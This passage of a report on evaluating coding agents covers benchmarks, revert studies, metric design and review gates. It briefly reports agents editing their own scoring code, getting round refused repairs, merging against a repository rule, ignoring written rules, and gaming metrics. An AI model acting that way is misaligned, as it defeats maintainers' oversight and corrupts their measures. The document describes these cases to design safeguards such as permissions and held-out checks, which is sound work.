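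Repeated proposals also add to review time, even when the first one was useful. *The Maintainer's Dilemma* describes how Google's agent Jules found a real security problem and opened a pull request. When the maintainer didn't merge it, Jules found the same problem on the next run and opened another, apparently because it had no memory of its earlier work and couldn't check which pull requests were open. The maintainer ended up with dozens of duplicates across two projects.

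GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) announced settings that let maintainers restrict pull requests to a project's collaborators or turn them off completely. These settings protect maintainers' time but also keep out useful proposals from strangers, so an agent that wastes reviewers' attention can harm other contributors too.

Net gain is harder to measure than merge rate. How long a pull request stays open is a poor measure of review time, because one that takes ten minutes to read may stay open all weekend. Maintainers would have to record how long they spend on at least a sample of pull requests, including rejected ones. They would also have to estimate what each merged change is worth, perhaps by asking how long they would have been willing to spend making it themselves.

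The estimates can be rough if the difference is large. Even if the maintainers had valued Agent B's changes at twice their true worth and Agent A's at half, B would still be slightly ahead, with a corrected net gain of 10 hours against 9.7 for A.

A bigger problem is that careless reviewing makes the net gain look better. If the maintainers merged everything from Agent A without reading it, the review time would fall to zero and the apparent gain would rise from 0.7 hours to 10. The value of a merged change therefore has to account for any faults it introduces. With Agent A's original figures, a single bug that took an hour to find and fix would turn the gain into a loss.

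## Does the codebase stay healthy over months of agent changes?

In experiments, code that agents keep extending usually becomes more complex and repetitive, and agents often break features that used to work. Studies of real projects haven't found a general rise in undone work, but they mostly follow the code for only a few months. They also don't directly measure how hard the next change will be.

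A codebase's *maintainability* is how much effort and risk the next change involves. The postage project is easy to maintain if adding a weekend surcharge takes an hour and breaks nothing, but not if it takes three days and makes French prices wrong. In *Maintainability sensors for coding agents*, Böckeler describes two early signs of trouble: small adjustments require editing more files than before, and changes start breaking things that worked.

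### How acceptable changes add up to harm

Suppose an agent adds a surcharge for parcels to Norwegian islands by putting another `if` inside `price`, which is the smallest safe edit. The next week it does the same for oversized parcels. After a dozen such edits, anyone changing the function has to work out how each rule interacts with the others. Another run puts its surcharge in a settings file, although the earlier ones are in the code. Duplicates also build up, such as four separate functions for rounding prices. A reviewer could reasonably approve each of these changes on its own.

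Restructuring takes effort now and helps only with later changes, so an agent judged on one change at a time has little reason to do it. In Böckeler's experience, agents will copy a piece of code a third or fourth time unless someone tells them to tidy up.

The harm from one change can be too small to notice, but it compounds over many changes. If each merged change made the next one take 1% more work, a change would take 2.7 times as much work after 100 merges.

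### SWE-CI: replaying a project's history

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests agents on many successive changes to a project. Each of its 100 tasks uses two versions of a real Python project, on average 233 days and 71 commits apart. The agents start from the earlier version and have up to 20 rounds to make the later version's tests pass. In each round, an "architect" agent studies the failing tests and writes at most five requirements. A "programmer" agent then edits the code to meet them, without running the tests. The next round starts from the edited code.

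The score for a round is the share of the gap that the agents have closed:

a = (tests passing now − tests passing at the start) / (tests passing in the later version − tests passing at the start)

If fewer tests pass than at the start, a different denominator keeps the score between −1 and 0. The overall score, EvoScore, is a weighted average of the rounds:

EvoScore = (sum of γⁱ × aᵢ) / (sum of γⁱ)

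Here *i* is the round number, and a γ above 1 gives later rounds more weight. Suppose 90 tests pass at the start and 100 in the later version. Over three rounds, one pair of agents reaches 96, 96 and 93 passing tests, and another reaches 93, 95 and 97. With γ = 1, both score 0.5. With γ = 2, the first pair scores 0.43 and the second 0.59, because the second was still improving at the end.

Among the 20 models tested, newer ones always scored higher than older ones from the same company. But *regressions*, where a previously passing test starts to fail, were common. Most models avoided them in fewer than a quarter of the tasks, and only two models, both Claude Opus, avoided them in more than half.

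EvoScore measures maintainability only indirectly, because a skilled agent can score well despite writing messy code. Chen and colleagues therefore also compared the agents' code with the human version on the problems the agents solved. The agents' code tended to get a better linter score for 15 of the 20 models, but for all 20 it tended to do worse on the maintainability index, a formula that takes complexity into account. The agents also changed fewer lines, and the researchers interpret the extra human lines as an investment in good structure. That may be partly right, but over 233 days developers also write code that no test checks, and the agents had no reason to write any.

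### SlopCodeBench: agents extend their own code

SWE-CI's agents start with a structure that people designed, whereas *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) makes agents build on their own early decisions. An agent writes a program from scratch and then extends it in steps called checkpoints, with 196 checkpoints across 36 problems. One problem asks for a code-search tool that handles only Python at first, then two more languages, and eventually another three. An agent that builds the details of Python into the whole program will find the later languages harder to add. The instructions describe only what the program should do, the tests are hidden, and each checkpoint starts a new session with no memory except the code.

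The researchers measured two kinds of decline. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. *Structural erosion* is the share of the program's complexity that lies in its most complex functions:

mass of a function = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = (mass of functions with complexity above 10) / (mass of all functions)

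Suppose `price` has a complexity of 12 and 36 lines, so its mass is 12 × √36 = 72. Two smaller functions have a mass of 12 each, so erosion is 72 / 96 = 0.75. An agent could easily game this measure by splitting `price` into two functions with a complexity of 7 each. Erosion would fall to 0 even if the code was no easier to follow.

None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed all current and earlier tests at 14.8% of the checkpoints. Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a separate pair of nearly identical branches for each of seven command-line options instead of a shared function. The program's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints.

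The table compares agents with 473 human-run Python projects. The last three rows show later models, run at a very high effort setting, from Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard.

| Code | Checkpoints passed | Verbosity | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-run projects | – | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Average of agent checkpoints | – | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.5, told to avoid wasteful code | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
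| GPT-6 Astra | 16.3% | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12.8% | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 13.3% | 0.24 | 0.47 |

The comparison with people is somewhat unfair to the agents because the researchers designed the patterns to catch waste typical of agents, and the agents were writing new programs without a reviewer. Erosion grew about five times as fast per checkpoint as per sampled commit in the human projects, but a checkpoint may involve much more work than a commit.

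Telling models to avoid a list of wasteful habits made their code less wasteful but mostly did not slow the growth of waste. Of the three models given these instructions, only GPT-5.4 produced code that improved from start to finish. With the instructions, GPT-5.5's erosion was well below the human average, but the model passed fewer checkpoints.

Later models write less repetitive code, and GPT-6 Astra's verbosity is below the human average. But the later models' erosion is about the same as GPT-5.5's or higher. GPT-6 Astra's erosion was 0.70 at medium effort. Small differences mean little, because effort settings vary and the leaderboard doesn't label the instructions used in each run.

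Recent models can also repair bad structure when asked. In Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026), agents rewrite a production system that kept crashing. Claude Fable 5 scored 91, close to the human reference scores of 89 and 96, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 33.5. The benchmark covers only one codebase, and agents were told to rewrite it, whereas in SlopCodeBench they had to decide for themselves that the code needed restructuring.

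### Does messy code make the next change harder?

Verbosity and erosion matter only if they make later work slower or riskier. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving an agent the same task twice, starting once from code that developers had written for the preceding tasks and once from the agent's own code for those tasks. The benchmark has 100 sequences of three tasks from 50 Python projects. Five coding systems, each with two models, produced 1,996 pairs of runs.

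Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they started from their own code instead of the developers' code. The gap was 14.0 points when all tests from earlier tasks also had to pass. The main cause was faults the agents had introduced earlier. Two thirds of the agents' codebases already failed a test from an earlier task when the next task began, and only 1.9% of the tasks that started from those codebases ended with every test passing. When the agents' code passed all the earlier tests and didn't already solve the next task, the agents did about as well as on the developers' code (+2.7 points, 95% confidence interval −0.5 to +6.1).

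*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) also found, across four benchmarks and four models, that building on agent code usually made later work less likely to succeed. Standard maintainability metrics explained little of the difference. The clearest warning sign in the code was subtle changes in behaviour.

So for the next few changes, a feature that an earlier change broke without anyone noticing is probably a bigger problem than an ugly function. The agents in Pan's study never saw the tests they failed, so a project with a good test suite should catch many such faults before merging. But sequences of two or three tasks are too short to show what happens after a hundred. The typical project in Pan's study also had only 1,744 lines of code, and agents did all the later work. People may find messy code harder to work with than agents do. However, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans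 Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which developers had no extra difficulty extending code that others had written with AI help.

### Rework and reverts in real projects

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) examined 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 and followed the merged ones for 90 days. One outcome was the *revert rate*, the share of merged changes later undone.

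| Author | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 11.4% |
| People | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% |

Only the rates for Codex and Devin differed significantly from the human rate, and even those differences may not reflect the quality of the code. The human pull requests came from 810 repositories, but about 70% of the agents' pull requests came from other repositories. Kraishan also looked for reverts only in the file that each pull request had changed most, and identified them by their commit messages. This method misses rewrites that aren't labeled as reverts, and may count reverts of other changes when a file is edited often.

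Kraishan measured rework as the number of follow-up commits to the same file per 100 lines changed in the pull request. The median was 0.5 for Claude Code and 5.3 for people. But Claude Code's typical pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for people, so the rates would differ by nearly as much even if both had the same number of follow-up commits.

No agent was best on every maintainability measure. Claude Code's additions had the deepest nesting and the most branches, while Codex left fewer "TODO" notes and overlong lines than people did.

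He and colleagues studied 196,212 pull requests and 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to use AI to double their merged pull requests. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests as before the order. The share of pull requests that were reverts stayed flat or fell slightly.

However, a stable share of a growing total means more reverts. In a model of each developer's own output, pull requests rose to 1.8 times their earlier level and reverts to 1.4 times, so the company had more failed changes to deal with even though the share fell. The company's total number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, and human review didn't keep up. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about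 39% to 21%. The researchers conclude that quality didn't drop suddenly, but they can't rule out slower damage, such as the growing complexity that He's earlier study found in open-source projects.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared more than 100,000 GitHub developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier, to see how much of the extra activity reaches users. Among developers who adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, commits rose by 180% and the number of projects they worked on rose by 50%, but releases, the packaged versions that users install, rose by only 30%. Each release therefore contained about 2.8 / 1.3 ≈ 2.2 times as many commits. Four app marketplaces also gained new apps, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise.

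Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to work that people still do, such as reviewing code and managing releases. That fits the strain on reviewers at He's company. Extra commits that repair or work around earlier ones could also widen the gap, but the study doesn't measure code quality directly, so it can't separate the two explanations.

The two studies of output are consistent. Both found large gains at the pull-request stage, where He and colleagues stopped counting, and Demirer and colleagues found that the gains shrank later. Kraishan, like He and colleagues, found that AI-written code didn't raise the revert rate overall, but also found large differences between agents. Developers chose the tasks for most of the code in these studies, so an agent that chooses its own tasks may do worse.

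### Four delayed measures

Measures taken after the merge have an advantage over the merge rate because the code has had time to fail, but they also have problems.

| Measure | Wait before reading it | What confounds it | How an agent could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revert rate | Days to about three months | Growing volume, weaker review | Replace bad code under a neutral commit message |
| Survival of changed lines | Several months or more | Unused code survives, and busy files change often | Work in quiet files, or build around old code |
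| Later defects | Months, until someone hits the bug | Number of users, how people label fixes | Call bug fixes "refactoring" |
| Files touched per small change | Until similar small changes recur | Size of the task, how the project divides its files | Put everything into a few huge files |

*Survival* measures how long a merged line stays unmodified. *Will It Survive?* (2026) tracked 648,959 lines in 215 repositories. When every pull request counted equally, agents' lines were 17% less likely than people's to be modified at any given moment. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) then tested how far such results depend on the researcher's choices. In nearly every analysis, code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly Copilot, was modified later than human code or at about the same rate.

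When Rahman and colleagues treated each line as independent, Devin's code was modified sooner in 15 of 22 analyses across repositories. But lines in one repository often change together in a single commit, so thousands of modified lines may represent only a few decisions. After the researchers allowed for this, a difference remained in only 3 of the 22 analyses, no more than chance would produce.

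Even a reliable survival figure doesn't show why code survived. The surcharge code in `price` may survive for a year because it works, because no one ships to Norwegian islands, or because everyone is afraid to change it.

Later defects are closer to what maintainers care about, but somebody has to trace each bug to the change that caused it. A study by He and colleagues found no increase in bug fixes, relative to new features, in the 7 or 14 days after an AI-written change. Two weeks is too short, however, for bugs that appear only when next year's tariff arrives. Labels for why code was modified are also unreliable. In a study by Rahman and colleagues, language models agreed with human judges about as well as the judges agreed with each other, while simple keyword rules did much worse. People appeared to modify Devin's code for different reasons than human code only when the keyword rules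 assigned the labels.

The number of files touched per small change is the closest of the four measures to the definition of maintainability. When Böckeler changed how users select a date range in the dashboard, the agent had to edit more than 40 files. A single figure like this can mislead because a project with many short files will have more files to edit, so it is better to compare similar changes in the same project over time. The measure also misses tangled code within a file. Adding an option to the 240-line function from SlopCodeBench might touch only one file and still be risky.

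### Böckeler's modularity reviews

Maintainers can also look for structural problems before they cause trouble. Böckeler tried two kinds of AI review on the dashboard, both with Claude Opus 4.7. The first used coupling figures, which count imports and calls between files. The model flagged a component that Böckeler had deliberately made central and a shared data definition of a kind common in such programs. It produced only one moderately interesting finding.

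The second review read the code itself, using a set of published instructions for judging modularity, or how well a program divides into separate parts. It found much more:

- Three nearly identical files handled requests to the server, so a change to error handling would have to be made three times.
- Two pages fetched their data in the same way, but a third had its own version.
- The chat space and date range passed separately through every level of the program, which explained the 40-file change.
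- Some login code was in a component where a developer adding a feature could easily miss it.

This review also recognised that the central components had a purpose. Böckeler then repeated it with access to the coupling figures, which mostly confirmed what the model had found by reading. The better results may be partly due to the more detailed instructions, since the first review had little guidance on what good structure looks like. The test also covered only one small application, and Böckeler alone judged which findings were useful.

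Böckeler counts these reviews among the checks to run repeatedly, though less often than tests or linting, to catch problems that build up over time. The findings are useful for planning repairs, but their number would be a poor success measure, because the second run found a problem the first had missed, although nothing suggests the code had got worse in between.

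## How can maintainers specify and check an improvement?

Maintainers can write down a goal, choose one number that tends to move with it, restrict how the agent may raise that number, and check a random sample of the results by hand. Most of the effort goes into the checks. *From autoresearch to autoimprove* describes a tool that runs keep-or-revert loops from a one-page specification. In a trial on a document-search program, building the test questions and the scoring script took longer than running all 14 experiments.

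### A specification for the postage project

Suppose the postage project has grown to 40,000 lines of Python, with 1,100 tests and three maintainers. Customers paid the wrong price twice last year, both times after a carrier changed its prices. The maintainers want a nightly agent to strengthen the tests for the pricing code. A mutation tool inserts 2,000 small faults into that code, one at a time, and the existing tests detect 1,240 of them, or 62%.

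```
goal: A wrong price should fail a test before a customer pays it.

may change:      new files in tests/pricing/, nothing else
expected prices: from the carriers' published lists, with the page
if the program disagrees with a list: open an issue, change nothing

gates:           all existing tests pass
                 new tests pass 20 times in a row
                 new tests call only the public price() function
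                 at most 100 added lines
main metric:     inserted faults detected (now 1,240 of 2,000)
minimum gain:    5 more faults per proposal
guard metrics:   full test run <= 4 min 24 s (now 4 min)
                 tests broken by one price change <= 4 (now 2)
open proposals:  at most 3
budget:          1 hour and $3 a night

stop at:         1,800 faults, 10 fruitless nights, or 6 months
switch off if:   the agent tries to get around a permission
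                 2 of 10 audited changes are bad
                 maintainers merge fewer than 10 of the last 20
                 the held-out score gains less than half as much
```

The goal is narrow because no single score can measure everything that "improve the pricing code" could mean. The goal also lets the maintainers judge the score they chose. If the score reaches 90% and customers still pay wrong prices, the score was a poor choice.

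The agent may only add test files, so it can't change a price to make a test pass or weaken an existing test. Expected prices come from the carriers' lists because a test copied from the program's current output would treat any existing mistake as correct. When the program and a list disagree, the agent reports the problem. If it had to make its tests pass and couldn't report the problem, it would have a reason to write down the wrong price.

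The gates deal with common faults in new tests. A test that fails at random one time in ten has a 59% chance of passing five times in a row, but a 12% chance of passing 20 times in a row. Tests that call only the public function still work after someone restructures the code behind it. The 100-line limit keeps a review to about ten minutes. Other goals need different gates, and *From autoresearch to autoimprove* lists the likely damage from each goal: an agent told to make a program faster may skip work or remove checks, and one told to make it smaller may remove features.

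The main metric is fast enough to use every night. A new test only has to run against the 760 faults that no test detects yet. At one second per fault, this takes about 13 minutes, so the agent can make about four attempts within its hour.

Requiring each proposal to detect at least five more faults limits the time reviewers spend. The agent needs to detect 560 more faults to reach its target of 1,800, which would take at most 112 reviews, or about 19 hours. If the minimum were one fault, it could take 560 reviews and 93 hours.

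One guard metric limits how long every developer waits for the test suite. The suite is 24 seconds under that limit, which leaves about a fifth of a second for each of the 112 proposals. The other guard metric counts how many tests fail when a program raises a price in the tariff table by a cent, testing one price at a time. Somebody has to update all of those tests whenever a carrier changes that price, so this metric discourages redundant tests.

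With at most three proposals open, the maintainers have no more than half an hour of reading waiting at any time. Déramond caps the queue for the same reason. If the maintainers merge about five proposals a week, the work takes at most 22 weeks, within the six-month limit.

The target is 90% rather than 100% because some of the faults are impossible to detect with tests, and because Atlassian's assistant wrote redundant tests when it tried to detect the last few. Ten fruitless nights cost at most $30. A loop can stop much sooner if someone is waiting for it. *Practical Loop Engineering* (Osmani, 2026) gives the example of a loop that tries to speed up a web page and stops after two attempts in a row without improvement, or ten attempts in total.

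The switch-off conditions also need numbers, because maintainers who have put months into an agent may be slow to give up on it. Suppose the agent is switched off when two or more changes in a block of ten audits are bad. If 5% of its changes are bad, this happens in about 9% of blocks, and if 30% are bad, it happens in 85%, so the rule rarely switches off a good agent and usually switches off a poor one. The minimum merge rate depends on review time. If a merged proposal is worth 30 minutes and each review takes ten, the agent breaks even at a merge rate of 33%, and a minimum of 50% allows for errors in those estimates.

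### Keeping the agent away from its own evaluation

The agent must not be able to edit the checks, their settings or the record that maintainers use to judge it. For the postage project, the checks are the existing tests and the list of faults. The settings include the linter's configuration, the CI files and the specification itself. The record is the log of each night's results. In earlier cases without this protection, the agents that predicted tennis results wrote corrections into their own scoring code, and Evergreen's comments described repairs that GitHub had refused.

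A written prohibition isn't enough. *Only the Human Merges* (Grazier, 2026) describes two rules in the repository of Whelk, a product that Grazier, its only human developer, builds with a team of agents. One rule prohibited agents from writing comments in the code, but seven weeks later there were about 1,200 new ones. The other prohibited them from merging. An agent merged a change anyway in September, and four days later Grazier set the server's permissions to block agents from merging. As of mid-November, no agent had merged since. The two rules aren't quite comparable, because an agent has many more occasions to write a comment than to merge. But the server rejects every attempt by an agent to merge, whatever the agent's reason for making an exception.

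For the postage project, the server should reject any pull request from the agent that touches a file outside `tests/pricing/`. CI should take the checks and settings from `main` instead of the agent's branch, so edits to them on that branch have no effect. CI writes the results to the log. The agent can keep its own notes, but nobody should count successes from them.

When a check is wrong, the agent should open an issue with its evidence, and a maintainer should correct the check in a separate pull request. If one pull request changes both the code and the check, a reviewer can't easily tell whether the code improved or the check became easier to pass.

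The same separation applies when a model does the checking. Osmani has one agent draft a change and another verify it. The second agent may notice, for example, that the first measured a page's speed only on desktop computers when most users are on phones. Claude Code has a `/goal` command that keeps the agent working until a model judges that the agent has met the stated conditions. Osmani warns that this model is not an independent checker, because it reads only the session transcript and doesn't examine the work.

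### Held-out checks and when to renew them

The agent can see the list of 2,000 faults, so it may write tests that catch those faults and little else. As a held-out check, a maintainer writes 200 more faults based on past bugs in the project, such as rounding in the wrong direction or applying last year's tariff. The maintainer keeps these in a separate repository that the agent's account can't read. Once a month, CI runs the tests against them and reports the results only to the maintainers.

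Suppose the main score rises from 62% to 80% over three months. If the held-out score rises from 50% to 65%, the new tests also catch realistic mistakes, but if it reaches only 52%, they mostly catch faults that are on the list. With 200 faults, a held-out gain of 9 points is uncertain by about 4 points either way, so the maintainers should apply the "half as much" rule only after the main score has risen by at least 10 points.

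Hiding a check takes care, because answers can leak in unexpected ways. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), Khatri copied the hidden tests into the project only after the agent had finished. Khatri also blocked access to GitHub and removed the later history, where the agent could have found the real solution. A similar leak can spoil a comparison between models. In Tessl's *Every Repo Is a Software Factory Now* (2026), Syme explains that a model can find hints in an issue or pull request left by a model that ran earlier. GitHub's system can therefore give several models the same work at the same time.

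Held-out checks become less useful over time. Each time the maintainers change the agent's instructions because of a held-out result, they pass on a little information about the hidden faults. Some faults also become irrelevant when developers rewrite the code around them. Replacing 50 of the 200 faults every three months limits both problems and leaves 150 for comparison with the previous quarter. The retired faults can join the visible list, where the agent can learn from them. If anyone shows the agent a hidden fault, that fault should move to the visible list at once.

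### Random audits

In an audit, a maintainer examines a merged change much more closely than the original reviewer did. For a postage test, the maintainer looks up the price in the carrier's list, breaks the code on purpose to see whether the test fails, and searches for an older test that does the same job. Someone other than the person who merged the change should do the audit, and the maintainers should agree beforehand on what counts as a bad change.

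A program should randomly pick which changes to audit. Auditing suspicious changes is also worthwhile, but it doesn't show how common bad changes are.

If a share *b* of the accepted changes is bad, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one is

1 − (1 − b)ⁿ

With *b* = 10% and *n* = 30, this is 1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%. Thirty audits are much less good at finding rare problems:

| Bad changes | Chance that 30 audits find at least one |
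|---|---|
| 20% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 96% |
| 5% | 79% |
| 2% | 45% |
| 1% | 26% |

Thirty clean audits therefore don't prove that every change is good. To find the highest bad rate that is still plausible, set the chance of seeing no bad changes to 5%:

(1 − b)³⁰ = 0.05, so b ≈ 9.5%

So a bad rate of up to about 10% remains plausible. After *n* clean audits, this upper limit is roughly 3 / *n*. Lowering it to 5% takes 59 clean audits, or about 20 hours of work at 20 minutes each. Lowering it to 2% takes 149, or about 50 hours. The postage maintainers audit two changes a week, so they complete 30 audits in 15 weeks.

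These figures assume that the auditor recognises every bad change. If the auditor misses three in ten bad changes, the chance of finding at least one falls from 96% to 89%, and after 30 clean audits, up to about 14% of changes could plausibly be bad. The maintainers can estimate how often an auditor misses bad changes by slipping in a few they know are bad.

### Stating quality that resists counting

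None of the gates checks whether a new test is easy to read. Suppose the maintainers want tests that "read like the carrier's price list". They could write this down as a principle, put it in the agent's instructions, have another model review each test against it, or correct the agent's work and feed the corrections back.

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes the best-known use of written principles. A small team at OpenAI built a product entirely with the company's Codex agent, reaching about a million lines of code and 1,500 merged pull requests in five months. Codex copied patterns already in the code, including bad ones, and the engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up. They then wrote "golden principles" into the repository. One is to prefer shared packages to new helper functions, which would rule out the postage project's four functions for rounding prices. Background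 agents now regularly look for code that breaks the principles, update a quality grade for each part of the product and open small clean-up pull requests. Most of these take less than a minute to review and then merge automatically.

If the account is accurate, this saved the engineers up to a day a week. But Lopopolo doesn't report how the grades changed or how many clean-ups introduced faults, and OpenAI sells Codex. The team also didn't separate the agent from its evaluation. Codex wrote the tests, linters and CI settings, and the same set of background tasks updates the grades and opens the clean-ups. The grades may be a good way to choose what to work on, but a rising grade is weak evidence that the code improved. Lopopolo acknowledges the team doesn't yet know how well the structure of such a codebase holds up over years.

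#### Do instruction files help?

An instruction file, usually called `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, is a text file that a coding agent reads at the start of each session. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the typical project's instructions are 818 words long and that 98.2% of projects with instructions include at least one rule.

These instruction files don't noticeably help agents solve more tasks. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested four coding agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects, with and without the files that the projects' developers had committed. The files raised the success rate by 2.4 points, which could easily be chance, and raised costs by up to 19%. Model-written files did significantly worse than the developers' own. Khatri also found no measurable benefit in 288 runs with two agents, but that experiment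 was so small that it would have missed even a 30-point effect almost half the time.

Instruction files are better at passing on practical facts. In the experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues, agents used the Python tool `uv` 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. In one of Khatri's projects, the file warned that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes, and Claude then ran it 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) compared runs with and without the files on 124 pull requests. The median running time fell from 99 seconds to 70, according to Treude and Baltes (2026), in *How Do Coding-Agent Harnesses Self-Evolve?*

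The experiments on task success count a task as solved if tests pass, so they don't measure whether instruction files make code more readable. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant here because it tested whether agents follow individual rules. It turned rules from real instruction files into small programs and ran them on commits that agents had made in the same projects. Of the 2,053 rules that could be checked, agents always followed 54.4% and never followed 37.3%. They followed rules about testing less often than rules about how to write code.

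These rates are rough, because half of the rules applied to three commits or fewer, and only 71% of a sample of the checking programs worked correctly. Still, the split between "always" and "never" remained when Voria and colleagues left out the rules with the least evidence. If you picked five rules at random from this set, there would be a 90% chance that agents never followed at least one of them. But maintainers still wouldn't know which rules the agents ignore. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) points out that an instruction file has no built-in way to confirm that an agent has followed it.

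Making files longer doesn't solve the problem. OpenAI's team tried one big file and found that it left less room for the task, went out of date and was hard to check. They replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to other documents.

#### Rules as programs, and reviews by a model

If a program can check a rule, an automatic check usually works better than a written instruction. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) turned instruction files into automatic checks that gave the agent an exact error message for each violation. On 300 tasks, 88.3% of the agent's final patches broke no rule, compared with 67.0% when the agent had only the file. The share of tasks solved rose slightly, from 53.0% to 57.3%.

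Sharma also tried a model that reviewed each patch against the file and wrote comments. After up to five rounds, only 50.3% of the patches broke no rules, a lower share than with no review. The comparison favours the automatic checks, because the same checks that gave the agent feedback also measured the result. People who examined a sample of the violations reported by the checks judged 83% of them correct. A model's review may also improve things that the checks don't cover. But the experiment is a good reason not to use a model for rules that a program can check.

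For everything else, a model needs specific questions. "Is this test readable?" invites a vague answer. A rubric for the postage tests could ask:

- Does the test's name state the price rule, such as "parcels over 2 kg to France"?
- Can a reader find the expected price on the page the test cites?
- Does the test contain any calculation that the price list doesn't?

The maintainers can test the rubric by having the model apply it to ten old pull requests that they merged and ten that they rejected for poor readability. If the model approves most of the rejected ones, the rubric is missing the maintainers' reasons for rejecting them.

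A model's score also loses meaning once the agent works to raise it. *The Agent That Never Merges* (Hutchison, 2026) describes a two-person company whose overnight agent answers an AI reviewer's comments until the change scores five out of five. Since every change that reaches the founders has a five, the score can't help them choose between changes, and Hutchison still decides whether each one is good enough to ship.

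#### Feeding corrections back

Maintainers' comments on pull requests often contain standards that nobody had written down. OpenAI's team turns such comments into documentation, and if agents don't follow the documentation, the team turns it into an automatic check. This is sensible, but a lesson from one change may not help with the next.

Treude and Baltes tested a similar process. After each of 30 sessions, Claude Code reviewed its own work and proposed changes to its instructions and tools, and the researchers chose which ones to try. They then gave fresh sessions a different task from the same project, with and without each change. In seven tests, the agents ran into the problem the change was meant to solve. Two changes eliminated the unwanted action, one reduced it, and four made no difference.

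The successful changes were accurate and specific. For example, one line gave the correct test command, and agents stopped trying a tool that wasn't installed. The same file included an instruction to run the linter before finishing, so the median session grew from 88 seconds to 156. In the unsuccessful cases, the notes listed some tests that were already failing but omitted the ones the agents encountered. One such list came with an instruction to treat any unlisted failure as the result of the agent's own edits, which caused extra checking on an unrelated task. Maintainers should therefore date each lesson, try it on a few later tasks and delete it if nothing improves.

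The right form depends on the guidance:

| Guidance for the postage agent | Suitable form |
|---|---|
| Use `make test-pricing`, because the full suite is slow | A line in the instruction file |
| Call only the public `price()` function | An automatic check |
| Use the shared rounding function | A written principle, with a regular clean-up agent |
| Tests should read like the price list | A rubric for a model, then a maintainer's judgement |
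| Don't add tests for Norway, because we're leaving that market | A maintainer's comment, copied into the specification |

### The dispute over gates and judgement

Developers who run these agents disagree about how much automatic checks should settle before a person reviews a change. In the interview with Tessl, Syme argues for automating as many quality gates as possible, because there is "just no point" in asking a person to review a poor pull request. Syme still wants human review, but only for changes that deserve the attention. The reviewer should also receive evidence with the change. In GitHub's own work on faster CI, that might be a pair of runs showing that a test's time fell from 120 seconds to 15.

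Engineers on OpenAI's team may review pull requests but don't have to, and agents often merge their own. Lopopolo argues that when agents produce far more than people can read, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive", but adds that this practice would be irresponsible in a project with less output.

Grazier takes the opposite position and personally approves every change to Whelk. Agents also review each change, but their findings are only advice. No type of change may merge on tests alone, and agents may not suggest reviewing only a sample. If the queue gets long, Grazier concludes that the changes were too large. Each change is limited to 1,500 hand-written lines and must merge on the day it opens. Grazier accepts being the bottleneck because people will trust the software with private data.

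The best argument for this position is that a change can pass every check and still be unwanted. Osmani once had an agent study competing products and prepare changes to fill the gaps it found. He read the research but not the code, and almost published the changes before realising that they would make the product more complicated for little benefit. No check would have stopped them, because the objection depended on what the product was for. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) describes several open-source projects that refuse pull requests from outsiders and have their own agents prepare fixes instead. Even in these projects, the agents typically leave merging to a person.

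However, reading every change doesn't guarantee reading it carefully. The evidence on merged pull requests showed that people approve changes that don't work, and a tired reviewer at the end of a long queue may add little. Gates apply the same standard to every change, however long the queue.

Much of the disagreement arises because people have different kinds of change in mind. Maintainers can rely on automated gates to accept or reject a change if they can describe a bad result in advance and easily undo it. A person has to make the decision if an objection might depend on plans, users or risks that aren't in the repository, or if one mistake could do lasting harm.

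| Change | Who or what should settle it |
|---|---|
| Remove an unused import or repair a dead link | Gates, with random audits |
| Speed up a function | Gates for correct output and a held-out workload, then a person decides whether the gain is worth the extra code |
| Add a pricing test | Gates and a short review |
| Add a feature or change how other programs call the code | A person, before the agent starts |
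| Change prices, payments or permissions | A person, who reads every line |
| Change a test, a setting or the specification | A person |

Hutchison sorts issues in a similar way before any work begins. An issue goes to the overnight agent only if a cheap model could fix it without asking a question. Issues that depend on a design document get a label that stops the overnight agent from taking them, and a person works on them with an agent.

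Maintainers can replace their judgement of a type of change with a gate once they have written their reasons down. Osmani's popular project doesn't accept translations, because the maintainers can't check languages they don't speak. This was originally a judgement about their own abilities, but it is now a written rule, so an agent can close translation pull requests on a schedule.

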